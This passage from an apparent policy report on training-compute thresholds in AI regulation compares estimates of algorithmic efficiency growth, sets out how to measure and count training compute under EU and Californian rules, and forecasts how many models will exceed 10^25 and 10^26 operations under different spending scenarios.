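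For example, suppose a developer's compute bill grows fourfold in a year while the share spent on its largest run falls from 10 to 5 percent. Spending on that run doubles. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.49, the run's training compute grows about threefold, whereas it would have grown about sixfold if the share had stayed the same. An estimate of s therefore has to come from the costs of individual runs, or from a compute bill and a separate estimate of the share that goes to the largest run.

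Total investment is more useful for judging how long the growth can last. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. Leading developers can outgrow the world's supply only by taking a larger share of it. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20 percent of the world's supply. If their capacity quadruples each year while the world's supply triples, their combined share reaches about 80 percent within five years. Their growth would then have to fall towards the world's rate, which is one possible cause of a spending slowdown.

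### The threefold estimate of algorithmic efficiency and its revisions

Researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency, which is not given in price lists or chip specifications, by comparing how much training compute models from different dates used to reach the same performance. However, developers rarely publish training compute, and few tests remain informative for years because new models soon score near the maximum on most of them.

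The usual estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They analysed hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Policy papers have since adopted the number. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for instance, uses it to argue that a treaty would have to monitor more and more computing to detect training to a given capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two to six times a year. The original estimate is much less certain than that, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year on updated data.

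Several later estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is the capability gained from a given proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of the training method. k was estimated by comparing models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, because each family used one method throughout. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

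That estimate depends heavily on k, which was estimated from only twelve models. Data from the Llama 2 family alone imply a gain of four times a year, while data from the Llama 3.1 family alone imply twenty. Across the three families, the possible values range from one, meaning no improvement, to fifty. Ho and colleagues also calculated the rate for the models with the best training methods at each date, regardless of size, and got about nine times a year.

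The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published an even higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper tracks the successive models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. The compute needed falls by a median of 16× per year across levels, or 60× in a weighted average. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks like a great improvement.

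MIRI's approach is close to what a capability-based threshold needs, because such a threshold has to follow the known method that uses the least compute to reach a dangerous capability. The objection is still strong, since replacing a wasteful method with an ordinary one produces a large, one-time saving in compute that should not be expected every year. A regulator could avoid most of the problem by basing the initial threshold on the most efficient model known at the time.

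Experiments have produced lower rates. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with old and new methods and extrapolated the results to 2023 computing budgets. They estimate that efficiency has grown by a factor of about 2.1 a year since 2012. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined each year's model designs and public training texts from 2019 to 2025. They found a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, with better text contributing more than better designs. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of California's threshold.

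Anson Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, covers most of this evidence. Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval of two to fifty times. He also gives a reason to doubt such a high number. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly growth would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs do not look that different. Better training data may account for much of the gain.

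| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 (one standard deviation) | Small experiments, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | None for the yearly rate | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95%) | Published language models, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | Test scores of the most capable models |
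| Epoch AI (Ho's review) | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) | Judgement, including post-training |
| MIRI | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) | Judgement about the coming year, based on 2023–2025 models |

### Why the estimates differ

One reason is that some improvements help large models more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. In their extrapolation, 88 percent of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, come from two changes that matter more at large scale: the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training text. A University of Chicago team likewise found, in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, that developing and validating the largest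 advances had required a lot of compute.

The exact figures deserve little confidence because they extrapolate from experiments below 10^18 operations to about 10^22. If the general finding is right, however, a and g are not independent. Some of the measured improvement in algorithms would come from larger training runs, and efficiency would improve more slowly if spending grew more slowly. Developers with small budgets would also have gained less than the published rates imply. At 10^16 operations, the total gain over a decade might be only twentyfold, less than the improvement in hardware.

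The rate also depends on the task. Patel and Han scored their models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, and expect that coding or problem-solving tests would have given very different numbers. Lawmakers concerned with biological weapons or hacking need the rate for those abilities, which none of these estimates measures directly. Developers can also tune models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

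Post-training compute counts towards SB 53's threshold, but developers publish too little about it for researchers to estimate a reliable trend. Yet the gains from post-training can be large. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute.

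Part of that gain comes from computation during use, which the legal definitions leave out. A model can answer harder questions by running for longer, and the user or developer pays for the extra computing each time. In a comparison based only on training compute, this looks like better algorithms. Distillation causes a similar distortion, because the smaller model benefits from the compute used to train the larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute.

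Agreement between estimates can therefore be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, lists three estimates, in which efficiency doubles every eight, six or seven and a half months. One of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), concerns the cost of running a finished model. It found that the price of achieving a given test score fell by five to ten times a year, and attributed about a threefold yearly gain to algorithms. This finding is useful for predicting what AI services will cost, but is weak evidence of how much compute a developer needs for training.

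For a threshold that tracks capability, the higher estimates are probably closer to the rate that matters. The experiments that gave 1.57 and 2.1 excluded post-training, distillation and longer reasoning, all of which can make a model below the threshold more dangerous. The higher estimates include at least some of these effects but are much less precise. Three is a reasonable cautious value for planning, and a regulator should test any proposed threshold against annual gains of at least two to ten times.

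### The two drift formulas

Let T0 be the threshold on the day it takes effect and t the number of years since then. On that day, a model at the threshold has an effective compute of T0. After t years, each operation achieves as much as a^t operations did at the start, so a developer can reach the same capability with T0 divided by a^t. A threshold that holds capability constant is therefore

T(t) = T0 / a^t

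Over the same period, the largest training run grows by a factor of g^t. To remain at the same fraction of the largest run, the threshold has to grow equally fast:

T(t) = T0 × g^t

If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of a = 3 per year and the compute used in the largest training runs grows by g = 4.5, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, after two years to hold capability constant. To keep pace with the largest runs, it would have to rise to 10^26 × 20.25, or about 2 × 10^27, which is about 180 times higher. After t years, the ratio between the two thresholds is (g × a)^t. This is also the growth in the largest run's effective compute, so a single threshold serves both aims less well the faster effective compute grows.

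The table shows the position after two years for different estimates of a. The three right-hand columns use low, middle and high growth rates in training compute from the published range. At those rates, a threshold that keeps pace with the largest runs would rise to 1.1 × 10^27, 2.0 × 10^27 or 3.6 × 10^27.

| Efficiency gain per year (a) | Threshold that holds capability constant | Gap if g = 3.3 | Gap if g = 4.5 | Gap if g = 6 |
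|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 4.1 × 10^25 | 27 times | 50 times | 89 times |
| 2.1 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 48 times | 89 times | 159 times |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 98 times | 182 times | 324 times |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 392 times | 729 times | 1,296 times |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1,089 times | 2,025 times | 3,600 times |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 4,356 times | 8,100 times | 14,400 times |

The gap is large even with the lowest estimates, but the size of each adjustment depends on which estimates are right. Over two years, the range of estimates for g produces frontier-tracking thresholds that differ by a factor of about three. The range for a produces capability-tracking thresholds that differ by a factor of about 160, from just below California's current threshold to far below the European one.

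The capability formula also assumes that efficiency improves equally at every scale. If small models gain less than large ones, the true threshold falls more slowly than T0 / a^t, because the formula applies the frontier's rate of progress to smaller and smaller runs. Nobody has run the experiments between 10^24 and 10^26 operations needed to measure the difference.

Errors in either growth rate compound over time. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of between two and ten a year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP after one year to hold capability constant. The top of that range is five times the bottom, and the ratio grows to 25 after two years and 125 after three. A regulator who sets the threshold to track the largest training runs can correct the forecast whenever a developer discloses the size of a new run. A regulator who sets it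 to track capability has to test models below the threshold to find out whether it is still low enough.

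## Counting the models above a threshold

Growth rates describe the largest training runs, but a regulator's workload depends on how many models exceed the threshold. Two regulators with the same threshold can count different numbers of models if they measure training compute differently or include different things in it.

### Measuring one model's training compute

The hardware method works out how many operations the chips performed. If a developer runs N chips for L seconds, each with a peak speed of H operations per second, the training compute is

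C = N × L × H × U

where U is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. For language models it is usually between 20 and 60 percent, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) applies this method to an unnamed language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. With a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50 percent, the total comes to just over 6.5 × 10^23.

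The parameter method works out how many operations the training required. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters afterwards, so

C = 6 × P × D

where P is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The word "active" matters because some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token.

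Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 operations. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues compare this with a fuller calculation of 4.06 × 10^25, which includes the work of relating distant words in long texts. The simple formula falls only about 6 percent short because most of the training used texts of about 8,000 tokens. A developer that trained mainly on very long texts would need the fuller calculation.

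A regulator can use each method to check the other. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, which at 40 percent utilisation would perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations in about 68 days. Large training runs usually last two to four months, so that total is plausible. If a developer's declared total implied that its chips had been busy for only a week, a regulator would have reason to question it.

The two methods seldom give exactly the same result. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models with enough published information for both, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the difference can reach a factor of two. The number format alone could cause a difference that large, since an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

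These differences matter for models close to a threshold. Suppose the parameter method gives 8 × 10^24 operations and the hardware method gives 1.12 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would require the developer to report both and use their geometric mean, 9.5 × 10^24, which is just below the EU threshold. The European Commission lets providers choose their method if they judge the estimate accurate to within 30 percent. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 when the true total was as high as 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

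Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulatory use because outsiders can check it without learning about the model's design or training data. But it measures all the computation the chips performed and cannot separate out the operations that a law excludes.

### What belongs in the total

Developers increasingly use compute to generate training data, and it is less obvious how much of this compute counts as training. Under the AI Act's recitals, training compute includes compute used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and the European Commission accordingly tells providers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test that would include an operation only if it updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current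 state.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each task. The six-operation formula covers the computing used to train on those attempts but not the computing used to produce them, which can be far greater. When DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero was learning the board game Go, choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the practice games depended on how well the model played at the time. The Commission's general rule also counts both, but it excludes the computing used to train any separate model that scores the attempts.

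Reinforcement learning now makes up a substantial part of some models' training compute. DeepSeek used about 20 percent of DeepSeek-R1's training compute on post-training. Erben and colleagues would excuse developers from tracking minor techniques that together make up less than 20 percent of the total. A developer that used 9 × 10^24 operations on initial training and 2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning might then report only the first figure, even though the total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the EU threshold.

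Other improvements take too little computing to show up under any counting rule. The developers of Tülu 405B, a modified version of Llama 3.1, trained it to prefer the better of two answers. This training took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly one part in 80,000 of the total for Llama 3.1, and helped raise Tülu's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

Synthetic data, which is training material generated by an AI model, can add a lot to the total. The Commission counts the computing used to generate such data if the data are not publicly accessible, including data the developer discards. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, all 100 count. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes six. If the generator is the same size as the new model and the developer keeps one token in ten, generation takes 20 operations per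 parameter for each token kept. Including generation then more than quadruples the total for that data.

Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, though they acknowledge that the Act's recital names synthetic data generation. They also worry about treating a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it. The Commission's wording covers private data from either source, but a buyer would have to find out how much data the seller had discarded. A developer could also reduce its compute total by publishing the data, since the Commission does not count compute used to generate public data.

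When a company distills a large model into a smaller one, the Commission excludes the computing used to train the larger parent from the smaller model's total. A company could train a parent with 2 × 10^26 operations, twenty times the EU threshold, and use it to teach a smaller model with 5 × 10^24. Taken alone, the smaller model would be below the threshold, even though it owes much of its ability to the parent. However, the Commission also treats everything a provider develops from its own large training run as one model, and it lists distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary between models. A provider's own distilled model might therefore be subject to the same duties as its parent, while a competitor's distilled copy would count as a separate model with a low total.

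The widest disagreement concerns models built from the parameters of other models. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into a mixture of experts, the Commission adds their totals to get 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest total, 10^25, because combining models does not increase their capabilities in proportion. This tenfold difference equals the gap between the European and Californian thresholds.

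SB 53 mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data or distillation, so the same model could have different compute totals in Europe and California.

### When another company modifies a model

When a company retrains another developer's model, the European Commission has to decide whether that company has become the provider of a new model. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

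If a company modifying another company's model does not know how much computing was used to train the original and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model is in the systemic-risk category, and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. If Meta had kept the details of Llama 3.1 405B secret, a company modifying it could have become a provider after about a quarter as much computing as it needs with those details public.

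The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of text takes more operations for a large model than for a small one. Under a fixed number, such as the 3 × 10^25 operations in California's vetoed SB 1047, a small model would need much more retraining than a large one before the rule applied. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model and crosses the one-third threshold must meet the extra duties for the modified version. The Commission expects few modifications to cross the threshold at present.

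The one-third rule leaves a small gap just below the EU threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total, 1.05 × 10^25, exceeds the threshold, but the modification is only 31 percent of the original, so the rule does not make the second company a provider. This can happen only when the original model used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. The Commission could still handle such a case individually, since the rule is not binding.

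### Forecasting the number of models

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models will exceed each threshold by estimating the world's total training compute and dividing it among models of different sizes.

Kumar and Manning begin with all the computing used for AI, including serving users. The training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 6.3 a year between 2017 and 2023, while Dean's forecast implies that AI computing as a whole will grow by a factor of 3.4 a year. They give Dean's figure three times as much weight, a choice they acknowledge is subjective, and get a median of about 4.1. They then assume that 40 percent of the computing goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

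They next estimate the size of the largest run by assuming that it uses between 5 and 50 percent of each year's training compute, a range that reflects past variation. GPT-3 accounted for 46 percent of the total for notable models in 2020, while Google's Minerva, the largest model of 2022, accounted for 15 percent.

Kumar and Manning divide the year's compute into bands by how far models fall below the largest run. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90 percent of training compute, and those in the next tenfold band for about 9 percent. The pattern was similar in earlier years, so they extend it to 2028. They then fill each band with randomly chosen models until its compute runs out, and count how many exceed each threshold. They repeat the process 1,000 times with different inputs.

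The number of models depends strongly on the largest run's share of total compute. Suppose developers use 10^28 operations in a year, 90 percent of them on models within a factor of ten of the largest. If the largest run uses half of the total, these models range from 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27 operations. The others in this range share the remaining 4 × 10^27, so the range contains at most nine models, including the largest. If the largest run uses only 5 percent of the total, the range is 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 operations and contains at least 18 models.

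The table gives the median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

These are running totals that include models no longer in use. A regulator who examines each model once, on release, needs the yearly increase instead. In 2028, the medians rise by 48 models for 10^25 and by 34 for 10^26. A threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would cover about 15 new models a year. Under the AI Act, providers must keep assessing a model's risks while it remains on the market, so European officials also need to know how many older models are still available.

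Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the size of the largest training run from spending on the computing cluster, hardware price-performance and the length of training. It separately projects the number of notable models released each year, which grows by 18 percent annually in its median scenario. Epoch AI then assigns each model an amount of training compute, using the historical spread below the largest run, adjusted for how many models it expects near the top.

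Epoch AI's median projection is about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's medians for nearly the same first three dates are 7, 24 and 47, so the forecasts start close but differ considerably by 2028. Their early agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models. Epoch AI's alternative scenarios range from about 10 to 80 models by the start of 2027, and from about 60 to more than 500 by 2030.

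In the first few years, Epoch AI's projection depends most on how many models come within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute. The historical trend in that number is weak, and the scenarios for 2030 range from 3 to 56 models a year, with 11 in the median case. By 2030 the number matters less for a count above 10^26, because the largest runs will be so far above that threshold that most models over it will have used much less compute than the largest.

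The study by Erben and colleagues gives a much wider range, 25 to 2,007 models, partly because it combines forecasts for August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. The low and high ends probably belong to different dates, and neither is much use for planning. Epoch AI had already counted 30 models above 10^25 by April 2025, before the first of those dates. The high figure of 2,007 would be more than half of the roughly 3,700 AI models, of every size and period, in its database.

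### The forecasts so far

Kumar and Manning tested their method against the number of models above 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 in each year from 2020 to 2023. All twelve counts fell within the method's 90 percent intervals. For 2023, the method gave 13 to 44 models above 10^24, and the database contained 19. Kumar and Manning describe this as considerable evidence for the forecasts, but they had used data from 2017 to 2023 to choose the method's inputs. The test therefore shows that the method can reproduce counts from years used to choose its inputs, which is easier than predicting counts for new years.

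In an earlier extrapolation from April 2024, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) calculated in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that the largest models would pass 10^26 operations that year if training compute kept growing fourfold annually. Grok 3 passed that level in February 2025, slightly later than projected.

Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* is the best available check on the newer forecasts. In November 2026 it listed 33 models, but the newest dated from around the middle of 2025, so it can test the forecasts only for early 2025. Kumar and Manning's median forecast rises from 23 models at the end of 2024 to 45 a year later, which implies about 34 in mid-2025, close to Epoch AI's count.

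The list contains only two models above 10^26: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, speculatively estimated at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI's wider database also includes Grok 4, bringing the total to three. Kumar and Manning's median implies three or four by the middle of the year. Epoch AI projected about 10 by the start of 2026, which would have required roughly seven more within six months. The forecasts for the end of 2026 remain untested because Epoch AI has little data on closed models since early 2025.

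The 33 models above the threshold come from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the models. A regulator that reviews one safety framework per company, as California's law provides, therefore has fewer frameworks to read than there are models.

### Why published counts differ

Even the count of 33 is uncertain, because some training compute is undisclosed. Epoch AI rates only nine of its estimates as high-precision, and for eight models it gives no figure, only a judgement that they probably exceed 10^25. It also names 22 models that are probably below the threshold but might exceed it. A regulator could use the same evidence to reach a count in the twenties or one above fifty, depending on how it treats the doubtful cases.

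When a developer publishes too little for either measurement method, Epoch AI often estimates training compute from test scores. When it tested this approach on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the EU threshold.

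Inflection-2.5 is another doubtful case. Its developer said it had used 40 percent of GPT-4's training compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI still put the model at 10^25 FLOP because it outperformed a predecessor that had used that much. Better algorithms could equally explain the improvement, so the list may include a model that belongs below the threshold.

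Epoch AI's notability rules also reduce the counts. Models near the frontier nearly always qualify for its database, partly because a high training cost is enough for inclusion, but smaller models often do not. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10^23 operations. Of these, 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific estimate of training compute.

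This undercount grows as a fixed threshold falls further behind the frontier. Epoch AI warns that its projections could be too low by a factor of four or more for models two to three orders of magnitude below the largest. If Kumar and Manning are right that the largest runs will exceed 10^28 by the end of 2028, 10^25 will then be more than three orders of magnitude behind. Multiplying their median of 165 models by four gives 660, more than double the top of their 90 percent interval, which they note does not account for the undercount. The forecast for 10^25 is therefore better read as a minimum, while the forecast for 10^26 should stay accurate for longer.

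The history of the 10^23 threshold shows roughly how quickly models accumulate. Two game-playing systems passed it in 2017, and language models followed in 2020. By the end of March 2024, Rahman and colleagues had found 81 models above it and another 86 that might have been. A little over a year later, the count was at least 324. Some of that increase came from better searching, since the team had begun to look through leaderboards, model repositories and news in 15 languages besides English.

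The number of models above a threshold depends on whether variants count separately. In its projection, Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The list of 33 is meant to follow a similar rule, but it includes OpenAI's o1 and o3 as well as GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks o1 and o3 were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If they share a large training run with another entry, the Commission would treat them and that entry as the same model, which would lower the count. The count would be higher under a law that applied separately to every release.

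The number of models a law covers also depends on where they are supplied or used and when the law begins to apply. Four of the 33 models come from Chinese companies, and the AI Act does not apply to a model that nobody supplies or uses in the EU. Public databases also miss models that developers keep secret. California's definition of a frontier developer covers companies that have only started training, so a count for California should include models that the public may never hear about. The EU's rules normally begin to apply when a provider puts a model on the European market, but the European Commission says that this can include internal use if it is essential to a service offered to others.

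Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has exceeded or will exceed 10^25 operations, so the Commission should have a better count than any public database. Officials considering a lower threshold would also need to know about models below 10^25. Providers of those models generally have to record their training compute, but they hand over the figure only on request, and the Act exempts qualifying open-source models from this duty.

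## What a spending slowdown or overshoot does to a fixed threshold

The forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^25 or 10^26 operations assume that training compute keeps growing severalfold a year. A regulator who fixes a threshold for several years also has to consider much slower or faster growth. Slower growth leaves more time for better algorithms to produce highly capable models below the threshold, while faster growth puts the largest training runs further above it.

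### One developer in three cases

Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, and a developer's largest model so far used 2 × 10^25, about what outsiders estimate for GPT-4. In the slowdown case, the developer's training compute grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, roughly what better chips alone would provide on a flat budget. It grows by a factor of 4.5 a year on trend and 8 in the overshoot case. Algorithmic efficiency triples every year in all three cases. The cases are illustrative, and nobody has assigned them probabilities.

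If C is the developer's training compute today, T the threshold, g the yearly growth in training compute and a the yearly gain in efficiency, the developer crosses the threshold after

t = ln(T / C) / ln(g)

years. It matches the capability of today's 10^26 models sooner, because better algorithms also contribute:

t = ln(T / C) / ln(g × a)

The unregulated interval is the time between these two dates. During it, the developer can build models as capable as those the law originally covered without having any of the duties that depend on the threshold.

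| Case | Growth in training compute | Matches today's 10^26 models after | Crosses 10^26 after | Unregulated interval | Effective compute on crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 1.4 times a year | 1.1 years | 4.8 years | 3.7 years | 1.9 × 10^28 |
| Trend | 4.5 times a year | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 5 months | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| Overshoot | 8 times a year | 0.5 years | 0.8 years | 3 months | 2.3 × 10^26 |

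In the slowdown, the developer matches the least capable model the law covered at the start with only 2.9 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of the 10^26 threshold. It takes another 3.7 years to reach the threshold, and by then its models have about 190 times as much effective compute as that model. If spending stays on trend, they have only about three times as much when the developer reaches the threshold.

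The formulas assume smooth growth, but developers train large models one at a time. Suppose this developer finishes one a year. On trend, its next model uses 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and has an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^26. The model after that crosses the threshold, so the unregulated interval lasts a year instead of five months. In the overshoot case, the next model uses 1.6 × 10^26 operations and there is no interval. In the slowdown, the models of the second, third and fourth years all fall within the interval. The release schedule can therefore matter more than the difference between trend and overshoot, but the interval in the slowdown is long either way.

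The times in the table also depend on the developer's starting point, because they are all proportional to the logarithm of T / C. A developer starting at 5 × 10^25 operations would have an unregulated interval of 1.6 years in the slowdown, and one starting at 10^25 would have 5.2 years. The 2026 dispute over lowering the American threshold concerns real models in this range.

### Changing the efficiency estimate

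Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows vary too widely to rely on a threefold yearly gain alone, so the next table repeats the calculation with yearly gains of 1.5 and 5 times.

| Case | Interval if efficiency grows 1.5 times | 3 times | 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 2.6 years | 3.7 years | 4.0 years |
| Trend | 3 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| Overshoot | 1.5 months | 3 months | 4 months |

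The developer crosses the threshold on the same date in every column, because the law counts operations regardless of how well the developer uses them. Only the date on which the developer matches today's 10^26 models changes. In the slowdown, it matches them after 2.2 years with the lowest gain and 0.8 years with the highest.

With the slowdown, the interval lasts years at every rate of efficiency growth, between seven and twelve times as long as on trend. The claim that the trend interval is under half a year is less secure, since it does not hold when efficiency grows fivefold a year. Higher estimates of efficiency growth add little to the slowdown interval. It is 4.2 years with a tenfold yearly gain, and it cannot exceed the 4.8 years that the developer needs to cross the threshold, however large the gain.

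The cases also treat spending and efficiency as independent. If efficiency improves more slowly when training runs stop growing, as the results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest, a slowdown case should use an efficiency gain closer to 1.5 than to 3. The interval would still be 2.6 years.

A regulator who wants to cover a fixed level of capability should therefore worry more about a spending slowdown than about an error in the efficiency estimate. A fixed threshold brings developers under the law as their budgets grow, and in the slowdown that growth has stopped. Capability also grows more slowly, but the developer still reaches the original level, after 1.1 years instead of 0.6.

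Erben and colleagues base their approach partly on the premise that training compute "continues to outpace algorithmic efficiency gains", though they call the measurements highly uncertain. In the slowdown case with a threefold efficiency gain, efficiency grows faster than compute. If that happens, they write, regulators might have to lower the threshold and then add conditions, such as a development date, to keep old models out.

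### Over-capture a year later

For a regulator who wants to cover only the frontier, the gap between the threshold and the largest training run matters more than any one developer's progress. Suppose the largest run today uses 10^27 operations, about twice the estimate for Grok 4 in mid-2025. A threshold of 10^26 is then a tenth of the largest run, and a threshold of 10^25 is a hundredth.

The pattern in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a simple rule for converting these distances into numbers of models. Each tenfold step down from the largest run receives about a tenth of the compute, but each model there also uses about a tenth as much, so every step contains roughly the same number of models. The paper's median forecasts fit this rule well. They put 6 to 8 new models a year within half an order of magnitude of the largest run, 14 to 16 within one, and 20 to 24 within one and a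 half, or about 15 a year for each order of magnitude.

| Case | Largest run after one year | Distance above 10^25 | New models a year above 10^25 | Distance above 10^26 | New models a year above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^27 | 100 times | 30 | 10 times | 15 |
| Slowdown | 1.4 × 10^27 | 140 times | 32 | 14 times | 17 |
| Trend | 4.5 × 10^27 | 450 times | 40 | 45 times | 25 |
| Overshoot | 8 × 10^27 | 800 times | 44 | 80 times | 29 |

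Efficiency gains do not affect these numbers, so the table is the same whether algorithms improve by a factor of 1.5 or 5 a year. Overshoot nearly doubles the largest run but adds only about four models to the trend figure, because the count rises with the logarithm of the distance between the threshold and the largest run. An office with enough staff for 25 new models could probably handle 29.

The difference between a slowdown and the trend is larger over several years. A threshold of 10^26 goes from a tenth of the largest run to a hundredth of it in 1.5 years on trend, 1.1 years in the overshoot and 6.8 years in the slowdown. The number of new models per year doubles over that period. A regulator who wants to cover only the frontier has to revise the threshold quickly on trend or in an overshoot, but can leave it alone for years in a slowdown. If the regulator wants to cover a fixed capability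 instead, leaving the threshold alone does the most damage in a slowdown.

The rule of 15 models per order of magnitude is the weakest part of this estimate, because a slowdown might drive companies out of the market and an overshoot might attract new ones. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, developers finish the computing clusters already under construction, investment then levels off, and only one or two developers keep spending at that level. About three models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest run. With three models per order of magnitude instead of 15, only about three new models a year would exceed 10^26 in the slowdown case.

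Epoch AI's aggressive scenario, in which 56 models a year come that close to the largest run by 2030, has the opposite effect. Officials planning their workload should therefore watch how many companies train near the frontier as well as how much the largest one spends.

Only a regulator concerned with the frontier would count all of the extra models as mistakes. If efficiency triples over the next year, a new model trained then with 10^26 operations would have an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 operations at today's efficiency, even though the largest run would, on trend, use 45 times as many operations.

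### A raised threshold with nothing above it

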